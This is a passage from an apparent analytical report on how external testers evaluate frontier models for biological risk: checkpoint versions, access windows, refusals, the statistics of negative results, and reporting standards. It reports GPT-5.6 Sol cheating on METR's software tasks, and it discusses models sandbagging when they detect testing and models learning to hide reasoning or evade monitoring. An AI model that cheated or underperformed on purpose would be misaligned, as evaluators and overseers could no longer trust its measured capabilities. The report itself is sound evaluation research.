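| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 83% | 85% |
| Fixing real software problems | 35% | 38% |
| Agentic tasks related to acquiring resources | 25% | 40% |

OpenAI attributes the zeros in the first row to refusals, and the next two rows support this, since the model evidently retained its knowledge of biology. The rise on agentic tasks is harder to explain, because refusal training would not normally make a model better at using tools. The later version may have had other training as well, or the set of tasks may have been small enough for chance to affect the score. An outside team that tested only the earlier version would have overstated how much help customers could get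 with creating a biological threat and understated the model's skill with tools.

The cause of a change in score is not always clear. On a private test of laboratory work, OpenAI reported 63.2% for its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Extra training or fewer refusals could explain the gap. Fewer refusals explain at least part of the difference between the later GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra.

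Other changes affect what a user can get from a model without altering its weights. More reasoning effort, web search or a better harness can increase it, and a system-level filter reduces it. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.2 Pro, which spends more computing power on each answer, scored 63.2% on World Class Biology, compared with 56.2% for GPT-5.2, though the Pro score had a margin of 3.8 points either way.

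SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, so its results should still be a rough upper limit for a product released with lower settings. The results would not cover any new tool added at launch.

### How reports describe the tested version

| Model | Tester | Description of the version | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | "An earlier checkpoint" | OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Chen |
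| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | "An early snapshot" | Chen's version of a sentence in Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | An early checkpoint, then one that OpenAI later called final | METR |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two unnamed pre-release checkpoints | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | "Stated to be the representative launch candidate" | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | "The final checkpoint" | METR |

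Readers can infer from "earlier" and "early" that the model changed after the test, but not by how much. The phrase about Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not be Anthropic's wording, because Chen puts it in square brackets inside the quotation, which usually mark an editor's substitution.

SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended at most three weeks before OpenAI launched the model in late April. SecureBio ran its question sets on the later of its two checkpoints but does not state whether that checkpoint was the one OpenAI released.

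The description of GPT-5.6 Sol is better, although "stated to be" signals that SecureBio was repeating a claim it had not checked. METR described the same model more plainly as the "final checkpoint". The two groups may have tested the same version, but neither report includes an identifier that would let readers confirm this.

Even a developer may not know at first which checkpoint will be final. According to METR's dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to consider the second one final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

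METR therefore had the right checkpoint for a week before the preliminary report but could rely on only the last two days of testing. Its earlier work was still useful because METR had found seven faulty tasks by reading the early checkpoint's failed attempts, and it could recalculate the final model's result without them. A biology team could also use an early checkpoint to find broken questions and tools before the final model arrives.

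A product name can be ambiguous too. A reader asked which model METR had tested under the name GPT-5. Lucas Sato replied for METR that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this.

### The closest thing to a side-by-side comparison

SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 contain an unexplained difference. The checkpoint it tested in April scored 53.2% on World Class Biology, with a margin of 0.6 points. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, it reported a score of 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The test has 96 questions, so the gap is about six questions.

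Refusals are unlikely to account for all of the difference in scores. The April checkpoint refused 4.9% of the time, and answering all of those questions correctly would have raised its score only to 58.1%. The Codex harness is also an unlikely explanation, since it made almost no difference to Sol's score on the same questions. That leaves a change in the model, in web search or another setting, or in how SecureBio graded the answers.

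If the released model really was better, the April test understated its knowledge by about six points. An error of that size would not have changed SecureBio's main conclusion, because the April checkpoint already outscored every expert who had answered more than two of the questions. It would matter much more for a model scoring just below a threshold.

METR also made a very small comparison between an early and a later checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave the early checkpoint three attempts at each of two long software projects, and the later one two attempts at each. Every attempt failed, although one made notable progress. The two versions look similar on this evidence, but projects that neither version completed can't reveal a small improvement.

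OpenAI has tried to predict, before launch, how a model will behave in everyday use. It takes real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, has the new model write the last reply, and counts how many replies break OpenAI's rules. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations. The simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of content. Requests for help with biological weapons are presumably very rare, so the method is probably least accurate for them. OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after launch, because it had changed the method in the meantime.

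### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

On 6 August 2026, four weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI put a different model with the same name into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the two models only by month of release.

OpenAI treated the August model as High in biology, like the July model, after it passed three of the four tests OpenAI uses for that threshold. The card allows a direct comparison of the two models for the Critical threshold.

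| Test for the Critical threshold | July version | August version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which designed proteins will bind to a target | 7.6% | 5.27% | 30% |
| Designing DNA sequences that bind to specified proteins | 13.7% | 12.55% | 90% |
| Predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble | 0.529 | Not run | 0.600 |

The August model scored slightly lower on both tests that OpenAI repeated. The difference in DNA design was about six of 550 tasks, which could easily be chance, and the difference in protein binding may also be chance. This is the clearest published case in which two versions of a model with the same name were given the same biology tests, and it supports the view that an update need not change much.

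OpenAI considers a model Critical only if it passes a majority of the three tests. The August model had already failed two, so OpenAI skipped the third. This follows from OpenAI's rule, but the July version had come much closer to the threshold on the skipped test than on the other two, so a modest improvement would have been easiest to notice there. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra a month later, it retired the two tests it had repeated in August and kept the one it had skipped. The flaws it found in the retired tests could inflate scores, so the low August results still have some value as evidence.

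OpenAI took similar shortcuts in other fields. It did not rerun its tests of whether the model could improve AI systems, because the August version had performed much like the July one on several general tests. Its cyber results came from "near-final, representative checkpoints". OpenAI said it had added no training designed to advance cyber capability after those checkpoints, but it made no such statement about biology. Training for other purposes can also raise a capability.

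OpenAI reported no outside tests in the biology section of the August card, though its GPT-5.5 card had sections on SecureBio's and CAISI's work. An outside group may have tested the August model without OpenAI reporting it. If none did, releasing the update without outside tests is defensible, since it looked no more capable than the version SecureBio had already examined. But readers then have to rely on OpenAI's claim that SecureBio's findings still apply.

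Those findings are least likely to apply to refusals. The August card also compares three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, an everyday ChatGPT model that OpenAI updated in May and June. On difficult prompts about violent crime, the share of acceptable replies rose from 91.3% to 95.9% and then 96.7%. On gory content, it rose from 60.4% to 79.7% and then 82.7%. OpenAI ran these tests without its separate filters, so the gains came from changes in the models' own behaviour. None of the prompts was specifically about biology, but if a developer updated a model every month, results from a refusal test such as BioTIER might not hold for the next version either.

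### What a developer can vouch for

Testers can connect a test with the released model by asking the developer for written assurances, as METR did with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Sato wrote that METR had redacted the exact wording and some further details about the checklist, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

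According to a summary of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had shared any tools or elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results.

These assurances address some of the worst ways a test could mislead. For example, METR can't discover from the outside that OpenAI has a much better harness, but OpenAI can tell it. However, METR did not verify the assurances and assumed for its assessment that they were true. A developer could also be honestly mistaken, as the late discovery of the bug shows.

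The published assurances do not include a promise that OpenAI would release the tested checkpoint unchanged. METR learned which checkpoint was final from a separate notice. The assurances concern AI research and loss of control, since METR did not assess biological risk. Similar assurances for biological risk would need to cover any training after the tested checkpoint, especially on biological data, and any tools or reasoning settings available to customers but not to the testers.

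METR continued the practice with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire for that model. But METR warned that checking whether continued training was merely teaching models to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems.

### Checking the final version

Briefly retesting the final version provides evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Static benchmarks suit this best. SecureBio's virology score for GPT-5.5 had a margin of error of only 0.3 points, so repeating the questions should reveal a change of a point or two. A scientist could also spend an hour repeating a few conversations, especially any in which the earlier checkpoint gave a worrying answer.

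Outsiders can rerun some of the tests after launch without special access, but by then the filters are on. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to restore the access it gave before launch, with the same filters off. A quick rerun also checks only what the original tests covered. If the team repeated only the written questions, for example, it would miss a new skill the model had gained with tools.

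A version identifier could show whether a rerun is necessary. The developer can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard function produces from the file containing the model's weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. If the hashes for the tested checkpoint and the released model matched, readers would know that the weights were identical.

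Outsiders don't have the weights, so someone they trust would have to calculate the code from them on the developer's servers and confirm that customers were getting that file. A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, because compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the code even if the answers stay almost the same. The code also doesn't cover the filters or tools around the model. A dated name such as METR's "November 7th checkpoint" is much weaker proof, but it takes no effort to provide and at least lets two testers check whether they worked on the same version.

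### How large a change should trigger a retest?

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains something close to a retesting rule. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further "incremental development" was unlikely to create the dangers it studies. It defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes to the model's architecture or to what the model could access and do. METR tested Codex-Max partly to see whether it stayed within those limits.

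METR recognised that such a rule is circular, because someone has to measure the new model's capability to find out whether it needs measuring. It said it would in future define the limit by inputs such as elapsed time or the increase in computing power, which a developer knows before testing begins. But inputs are a cruder guide in biology, where a small amount of training on the right data might matter more than a large amount on other data.

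OpenAI's August update suggests a practical compromise, in which the developer runs a few quick tests and calls for more only if the scores change. The developer should compare those scores with the scores of the last version that outsiders tested. If it compares each update only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a retest.

The rule also has to suit the pace of releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days (four weeks) of access, even at the level they consider suitable for minor updates. That is about as long as the gap between the July and August versions of Sol. Outside testers would have to work continuously to test every update in full, so most updates will probably get a quick rerun at best.

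METR also left a margin for models that did not exist yet. On a pessimistic reading of the trend, it projected that OpenAI's models might reach a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it judged that even 20 hours would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was not robust, but it was still below the projection.

A late change to a checkpoint matters less with a margin like this, because the model would have to improve a great deal to overturn the conclusion. Biology testers would struggle to show a similar margin. Models already outscore the experts on SecureBio's written tests, and nobody has established what score on any test would correspond to the ability to create a novel weapon, so it is hard to say how much margin remains.

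## How much does a negative result after a few days prove?

A negative result should make readers less worried that a model has a dangerous capability, but how much less depends on two numbers that are hard to know. The first is the prior probability, *p*, meaning how likely the capability seemed before the test. The second is the detection probability, *d*. If the test never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the capability even though the test found nothing:

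*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If 30 of 100 models have the dangerous capability and a test catches half of those 30, the other 15 get a negative result. The 70 models without the capability also get a negative result, so 15 of the 85 models with a negative result, or about 18%, are dangerous.

| Probability before the test | After a negative, *d* = 0.9 | After a negative, *d* = 0.5 | After a negative, *d* = 0.2 |
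|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 26% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 88% |

The bottom row resembles the lower capability thresholds, which OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their best models as having reached. A negative result from a weak test should barely change anyone's mind about those. The top row may be closer to the higher thresholds, though there is no agreed figure. In that row, a negative result from a test with a 20% chance of detection lowers the probability that the model has the capability only from 10% to 8%.

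The same rule is simpler in odds. A negative result multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − *d*. If the test also flags a share *f* of harmless models, the multiplier becomes (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*), and the negative result is weaker evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to attempts to draw harmful output from a model. If a method succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds of danger to one-ninth of what they were. If it succeeds on 85% of acceptable models instead, the odds fall only to two-thirds.

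False alarms occur in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can solve some benchmarks based on genetic sequences by using simple features such as sequence length. The calculations below still assume no false alarms, the most favourable assumption for a negative result.

### Adding the number of days

The simplest way to bring time into the calculation is to treat testing as a search. Suppose a team that has not yet found the capability has the same chance of finding it each day, provided the interface allows it to be found at all. The detection probability after *t* working days is then:

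*d*(*t*) = *D*(1 − exp(−*t*/*T*))

*D* is the detection probability with unlimited time. Refusals, filters and poor tools can keep *D* below 1. *T* measures how slow the search is. After *T* days, the detection probability is about 63% of *D*.

The table uses a prior of 30% and a *T* of 10 working days. The first three rows match UK AISI's time with Claude Opus 4.6, SecureBio's with GPT-5.5, and the minimum in the EU's code of practice.

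| Working days | *d* if *D* = 1 | Probability left | *d* if *D* = 0.7 | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 24% | 18% | 26% |
| 6 | 45% | 19% | 32% | 23% |
| 20 | 86% | 5.5% | 61% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% | 11% |

These values of *T* and *D* are invented for illustration, and nobody seems to have published measured ones. The result depends heavily on them. With *D* at 1, a negative result after six days leaves a probability of 2% if *T* is two days, and 27% if *T* is 40 days. A team with finished tests and working software might have a *T* of a couple of days for the abilities those tests cover. *T* is probably much longer for an ability that needs a new test.

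The smooth curve is also a simplification. A team with a ready-made benchmark may learn most of what it can in the first few hours, while one that spends its first two days connecting the model to its tools learns almost nothing in that time. In the example with *D* at 1, losing two of the six days to setup would raise the remaining probability from 19% to 22%.

Among published work, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) comes closest to modeling this problem. It orders tests by the level of danger each targets and assigns a sensitivity to the tests at each level. In this setup, the chance of missing a dangerous AI model falls exponentially as the AI model moves past the threshold, but only if sensitive tests cover the levels it has reached.

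Their numbers are illustrative too. In one scenario, the threshold is at level 5 on a scale of 10, and testers have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that models have crossed it. If testing is sparse above level 6, that chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold is above the level where testing becomes sparse, the chance is over 80%. Biology testing may resemble this last case, because there are many outside tests around the lower thresholds and few around the higher ones.

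Bova and colleagues also looked at real evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, and found it difficult to infer the tests' sensitivity from the results. A published pass rate only describes how often a model completed certain tasks. To estimate how likely testers are to detect a capability, researchers would need to give them a set of models known to have it and count how often they found it in a fixed time. The experiments with deliberately underperforming models are a small step in that direction.

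Testers who lack measurements could ask experts to estimate ranges. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends this for AI-assisted hacking, using networks of linked probabilities that do not require data on past disasters. A biology tester might put *p* between 10% and 50% and *d* between 20% and 60%. After a negative result, the probability of danger would be between 4% and 44%. This range is too wide to settle a decision, but it is more informative than "no dangerous capability found".

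Estimates of this kind can look more reliable than they are. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate how likely various flaws were in an argument that a model was safe from cyber misuse. The models rated all but one of the flaws as highly likely, and their estimates varied little from run to run, but this consistency does not show that the estimates were accurate.

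### What more runs can't fix

Testers can miss a capability because a model's answers vary and they see only some of them (sampling error), or because the prompts, tools or settings fail to bring out the model's best work (elicitation error). Extra runs reduce sampling error but not elicitation error.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *q*, its chance of failing all *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest success rate compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence.

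| Runs without a success | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If every run fails, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper limit on the model's true success rate by dividing 3 by the number of runs, though the result is slightly too high when there are few runs. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Someone who made five attempts with that model would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

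Kaur applies the same reasoning to rare harmful answers. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a harmful answer lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. Kaur calculates that when harmful answers are sufficiently rare, no practical number of prompts would be enough. She does not claim that this applies to biological weapons, because nobody has reliable rates for them. She proposes using a method that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. A single trial of a method that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark.

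Elicitation error does not shrink with more runs. If a tool is broken, a thousand attempts will only show precisely how well the model does with that broken tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an extreme case from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With a different harness, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

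That example is old and unusually dramatic, but smaller faults are common. In its 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o, METR examined 152 failed runs. It attributed 68 to real limits of the model and 78 to spurious problems that looked easy to fix with general improvements to the setup. The other six involved trade-offs. More than half of the failures were therefore weak evidence about what the model could do.

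Biology tests have such faults too. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that two models sometimes gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions in a set of chemical and biological tests. The testers treated this as an artefact of the test and used a language model to extract the intended answers before scoring. Otherwise, some correct answers might have been marked wrong. A formatting fault is quick to spot and fix. But when a model uses a protein design program badly, a tester may need days to tell whether the model is poorly connected to the program or has a poor understanding of proteins.

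Testers can also overestimate a model. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR warns that this happens when they wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious. Even a team in a hurry therefore has to make the repair and run the task again, rather than assume that every odd failure is fixable.

A few runs with human help may be better than many automatic ones for finding the most a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. A person can watch a single long attempt and step in when a refusal or a technical fault stops it. This suits a short access window, although a success with help does not show how much the helper contributed.

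### How scores rise with effort

If testers knew how biology scores rose with effort, they could judge whether a week was enough. No curve showing this seems to have been published for biology, but UK AISI has measured such curves in other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They raised the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) allowed per attempt, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table covers five of the benchmarks, with gains averaged across six models.

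| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench, tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
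| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, especially on the first two benchmarks. On a set of cybersecurity exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their best possible scores remain unknown.

These results don't show clearly how much scores on a biology benchmark would change. HealthBench is the closest in subject, and its scores barely changed. But SecureBio's questions also resemble those in Humanity's Last Exam, since both require expert knowledge, and scores on that benchmark rose by about 12 points.

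Although the curve was flat, repeated submissions raised the proportion of good answers on HealthBench by 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues counted each model's best submission. The models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A biologist might recognise which answer to keep, but a novice might not, so the two could get quite different results from the same model.

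On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and about 9 when they did not. A tester with a scoring key can give this feedback immediately, but someone working on a real biological problem may have to run an experiment to get it. A score obtained with feedback could therefore overstate what the model would achieve in practice.

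Newer models generally benefited more from a large token limit than older ones. Testers who keep their settings fixed to compare models over time, as SecureBio does for its public dashboard, may therefore underestimate progress, because a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. They could avoid this by running every model at several limits, if the access window and quota allow it.

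The curves also measure effort only in tokens. With a high quota, a team can spend millions of tokens in an afternoon, but people still have to notice a faulty harness and improve it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions. That finding dates from 2024, and later models may depend less on elaborate harnesses.

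### METR's experience with o1-preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of o1-preview in September 2024 ended while the results were still improving. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. The models reasoned and planned well, and small changes to the harness had already improved performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, but METR's access ended before it had resolved them.

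In the search model, METR was still on the steep part of the curve. A low score on the last day is weak evidence if every repair so far has raised the score. The same score would be stronger evidence if the team had tried several different harnesses and the last few had made no difference. Testers can report whether their latest changes raised the score even when they can't estimate *d*, and this may be more useful to readers than the number of days.

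Two years later, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon on software tasks depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated, and more days of testing would not necessarily have solved that problem.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
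|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates use the same runs. Repeating the tasks would have narrowed the intervals, but METR would still have had to decide how to count a cheated task when estimating the model's ability. Discarding the cheated attempts was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

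METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this negative verdict on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In terms of Bayes' rule, METR relied more on a low prior than on a high detection probability. This was a reasonable way to use what it knew, but it made the check less independent of OpenAI than the word "external" suggests.

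A biology test could have the same problem with refusals, since its score depends on how the testers count them. If they choose the scoring rules before seeing the results, they at least can't pick the most convenient ones afterwards.

### Why several testers may count as one

Developers often list several groups that tested a model. If three teams working independently each had a 45% chance of finding a capability the model has, the chance that all three would miss it is about 17%. Three negative results would then lower the probability that the model has the capability from 30% to 7%. If the three teams ran the same tests in the same way, they would all miss the same things, and the probability would fall only to 19%, the same as after one negative result.

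Real testers fall somewhere in between. Suppose the interface hides the capability from everyone in 30% of cases, so that *D* is 0.7, and ten teams each search independently for six days. If none of them finds it, the remaining probability of danger is 11%, because all ten teams will miss the capability whenever the interface hides it. Multiplying their separate chances of a miss would wrongly give 1%.

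Kaur describes another shared weakness. If a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, the same behaviour distorts every team's results. However many tests the teams run, their combined evidence is then limited by how well the model's behaviour reveals its ability.

Some biology tests clearly overlap, including the questions that the American and British institutes shared for o1. The institutes assessed a pre-release version and called their findings partial and preliminary (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI and SecureBio both run SecureBio's virology questions, so if both had reported a low score on them, that would have been little more than one result.

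If two teams test the same checkpoint with the same questions, any difference in their scores beyond chance must come from their methods, and finding the cause may reveal an elicitation error. But agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they have worked differently, for example if one used a helpful-only version and another trained the model further. Scientists from different fields would also tend to notice different things.

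### Finding a capability and failing to find one

One well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do something. SecureBio's result on DNA screening, for example, would have been just as convincing if it had come on the first morning. Barnett and Thiergart call such a result a lower bound, since the model can do at least this much and may be able to do more with better prompts, tools or training.

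They argue that tests of behaviour cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the milder point that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task, because performance depends so much on the particular examples and prompts.

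A positive result can be wrong too. The model may have cheated, seen the questions in training, or relied on a shortcut that would not work outside the test. The tester can check for all of these by reading the transcript and setting a fresh version of the task. Checking a negative result is harder, because the tester would have to think of all the other ways the model might have succeeded.

Kaur points out that a negative result can be more informative than a single harmful answer when the question is how often a model gives harmful answers, rather than whether it can give one at all. Suppose a tester is trying to tell whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts, the tester would expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Seeing none is strong evidence for the lower rate. Seeing exactly one also favours the lower rate, but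 by Kaur's measure the evidence from seeing none is about 1.4 times as strong.

A week of testing may therefore be enough to support a claim that a model rarely gives harmful answers to ordinary prompts. But the same 520 prompts provide almost no evidence about whether a determined person could get dangerous help from it.

### When a short negative deserves some trust

A failure on easy tasks can be quite informative. If a model can't do something that any capable assistant in dangerous work would have to do, testers may not need to try the harder parts. Such a precursor test may take only an afternoon. Suppose testers start with a 30% probability that a model is dangerous, and 95% of dangerous models would pass the test. A failure lowers that probability to 2% if no harmless model would pass, and to about 5% if 60% of harmless models would.

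This works only if the tasks are necessary steps toward causing harm. Liu and colleagues recommend that the tasks in a benchmark match the steps on a pathway to harm, so that testers can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. If a model never completes one essential step, it can't complete the path alone. But a person could do that step with other software or a colleague's help, so a model's failure rules out less when the concern is a skilled team than when it is a novice.

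The argument can also fail in other ways. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as its supposed precursor, or so soon afterwards that nobody tests the model in between. A developer may also have trained the model to lose the knowledge that the easy questions cover. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an "unlearning" method that lowered scores on a test of hazardous knowledge while leaving general ability largely intact. The low scores did not establish that the hazardous capability was completely or durably gone.

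The larger problem is that frontier models now rarely fail the easy tests. Models that outscore virologists on practical virology questions have already passed most of the precursor tests that outside testers have ready. A negative result from a few days of easy tests is therefore most useful for smaller or older models, or for specialised models that know little biology.

A negative result from a short test is also more credible when the model differs only slightly from one that testers have studied thoroughly, because the prior is then low. If the prior is 5%, a negative result after six days lowers the probability to 2.8% in the search model. Most of the reassurance comes from the earlier work, and the week of testing is mainly a check that nothing unexpected has happened.

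To judge whether a step is small, comparing results on biology tests, with the same settings and the same treatment of refusals, would be better than comparing general capability scores, which combine results from many benchmarks. An overall score could hide a gain in biology alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also acknowledges that it is unclear what a given score means, and that faults in the underlying tests carry over into such scores.

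Small risks also add up over many releases. If each of ten new models had an independent 2.8% chance of being dangerous after a negative result, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 25%. The chances for successive versions of one model are not independent, so the true figure could be lower. But a developer that releases a model every month or two can't judge its testing by the risk from a single release.

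A negative result is more convincing when the model scores far below the threshold, because a small elicitation error would not change the conclusion. OpenAI's July version of GPT-5.6 Sol fell about 22 points short of the threshold on predicting which designed proteins would bind to a target. A gain of 12 points, about the average that McFadyen and colleagues got on the two most responsive benchmarks in their table, would not have closed that gap, but a change like the one from 5% to 71% in the cybersecurity example would have. The model was much closer to the threshold on the test with altered virus shells, so a much smaller error could have changed that result.

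A model can also be well below a developer's threshold and still be able to help someone do harm, if the developer has set the threshold too high.

How much a negative result proves also depends on who might misuse the model. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers have to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, but they don't have to find everything it could do. A tester with a helpful-only version, permission to train the model and a team of biologists has a real advantage over an amateur, even after a week. A government weapons programme could have more specialists and far more money than the testers, and if it kept its access, it could spend months on a model that they had for six days. A negative result after a few days is therefore more convincing evidence about novices than about well-resourced experts, who are the main concern of the higher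 thresholds.

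## What should a report disclose about access?

To judge a negative result, a reader needs to know which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it, which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. Some developers and testers publish these details voluntarily. The EU's code of practice requires disclosing many of them, but mainly to a regulator. California and New York require public reports, but these can be vague about outside testing.

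### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The most detailed checklist for this field is STREAM ("a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reports on benchmarks. About 20 apply to any one test, because some criteria are only for human grading and others only for grading by a model.

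Under STREAM, a report should name the exact model version, list the safeguards active during the test, and describe the elicitation in detail. It should also give the time allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Finally, it should specify what evidence would show that its conclusion was wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance.

McCaslin and colleagues also warn about reports that give results only for a version with safeguards, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

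The STREAM checklist has no item for the first and last days of access, or for the hours that testers worked. Its only question about time covers the period between the results and the launch, which can differ greatly from the time testers had. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 15 weekdays passed between SecureBio's first access and its final report, but OpenAI then had only four days before the launch. STREAM probably leaves out access dates and hours because it focuses on developers' own benchmarks, and a developer's staff don't lose access to the model after a week. It also leaves out red-teaming and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

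McCaslin and colleagues designed this checklist to assess how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer that described a weak test fully and honestly would therefore do well on it, though readers could at least see that the test was weak.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template that covers some of what STREAM leaves out. It has fields for the auditor's level of access and for the computing power, time and money available. It also covers how the developer selected the auditor, how the auditor was compensated, and any conflicts of interest.

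### The testers' own standard

Independent testers have formed a network called the AI Evaluator Forum. In its notice for the launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations, probably the one now called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, describes the standard under five headings: access, conflicts of interest, the tester's autonomy, transparent methods and sensitive information. SecureBio mixes AEF-1's requirements with its own ways of meeting them, so it is hard to tell how much of its description would bind another member.

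SecureBio promises to publish the configurations it had for each test, the tools and settings it used, and its access window. If its access was insufficient, it also promises to say how this likely affected its judgement of the risk. This last promise is especially useful because few readers can work out how a missing helpful-only version or a low quota affected a score.

The standard applies only to testers, so if a developer won't tell SecureBio whether a checkpoint is final, SecureBio can only report that it doesn't know. SecureBio also says it will publish independent reports "when necessary and helpful", so some tests may not get one. The published summary for GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the promise by leaving out the dates.

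### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). A developer that signs the Code must send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the EU regulator. The report must describe the access and other resources that outside evaluators received, unless the developer arranges for the evaluators to send this information themselves.

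The developer must also explain its choice of evaluators and include their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that. For each relevant test, the AI Office receives at least five random samples of the testers' prompts and the model's answers. These could reveal a formatting fault or a refusal that a summary score would not show.

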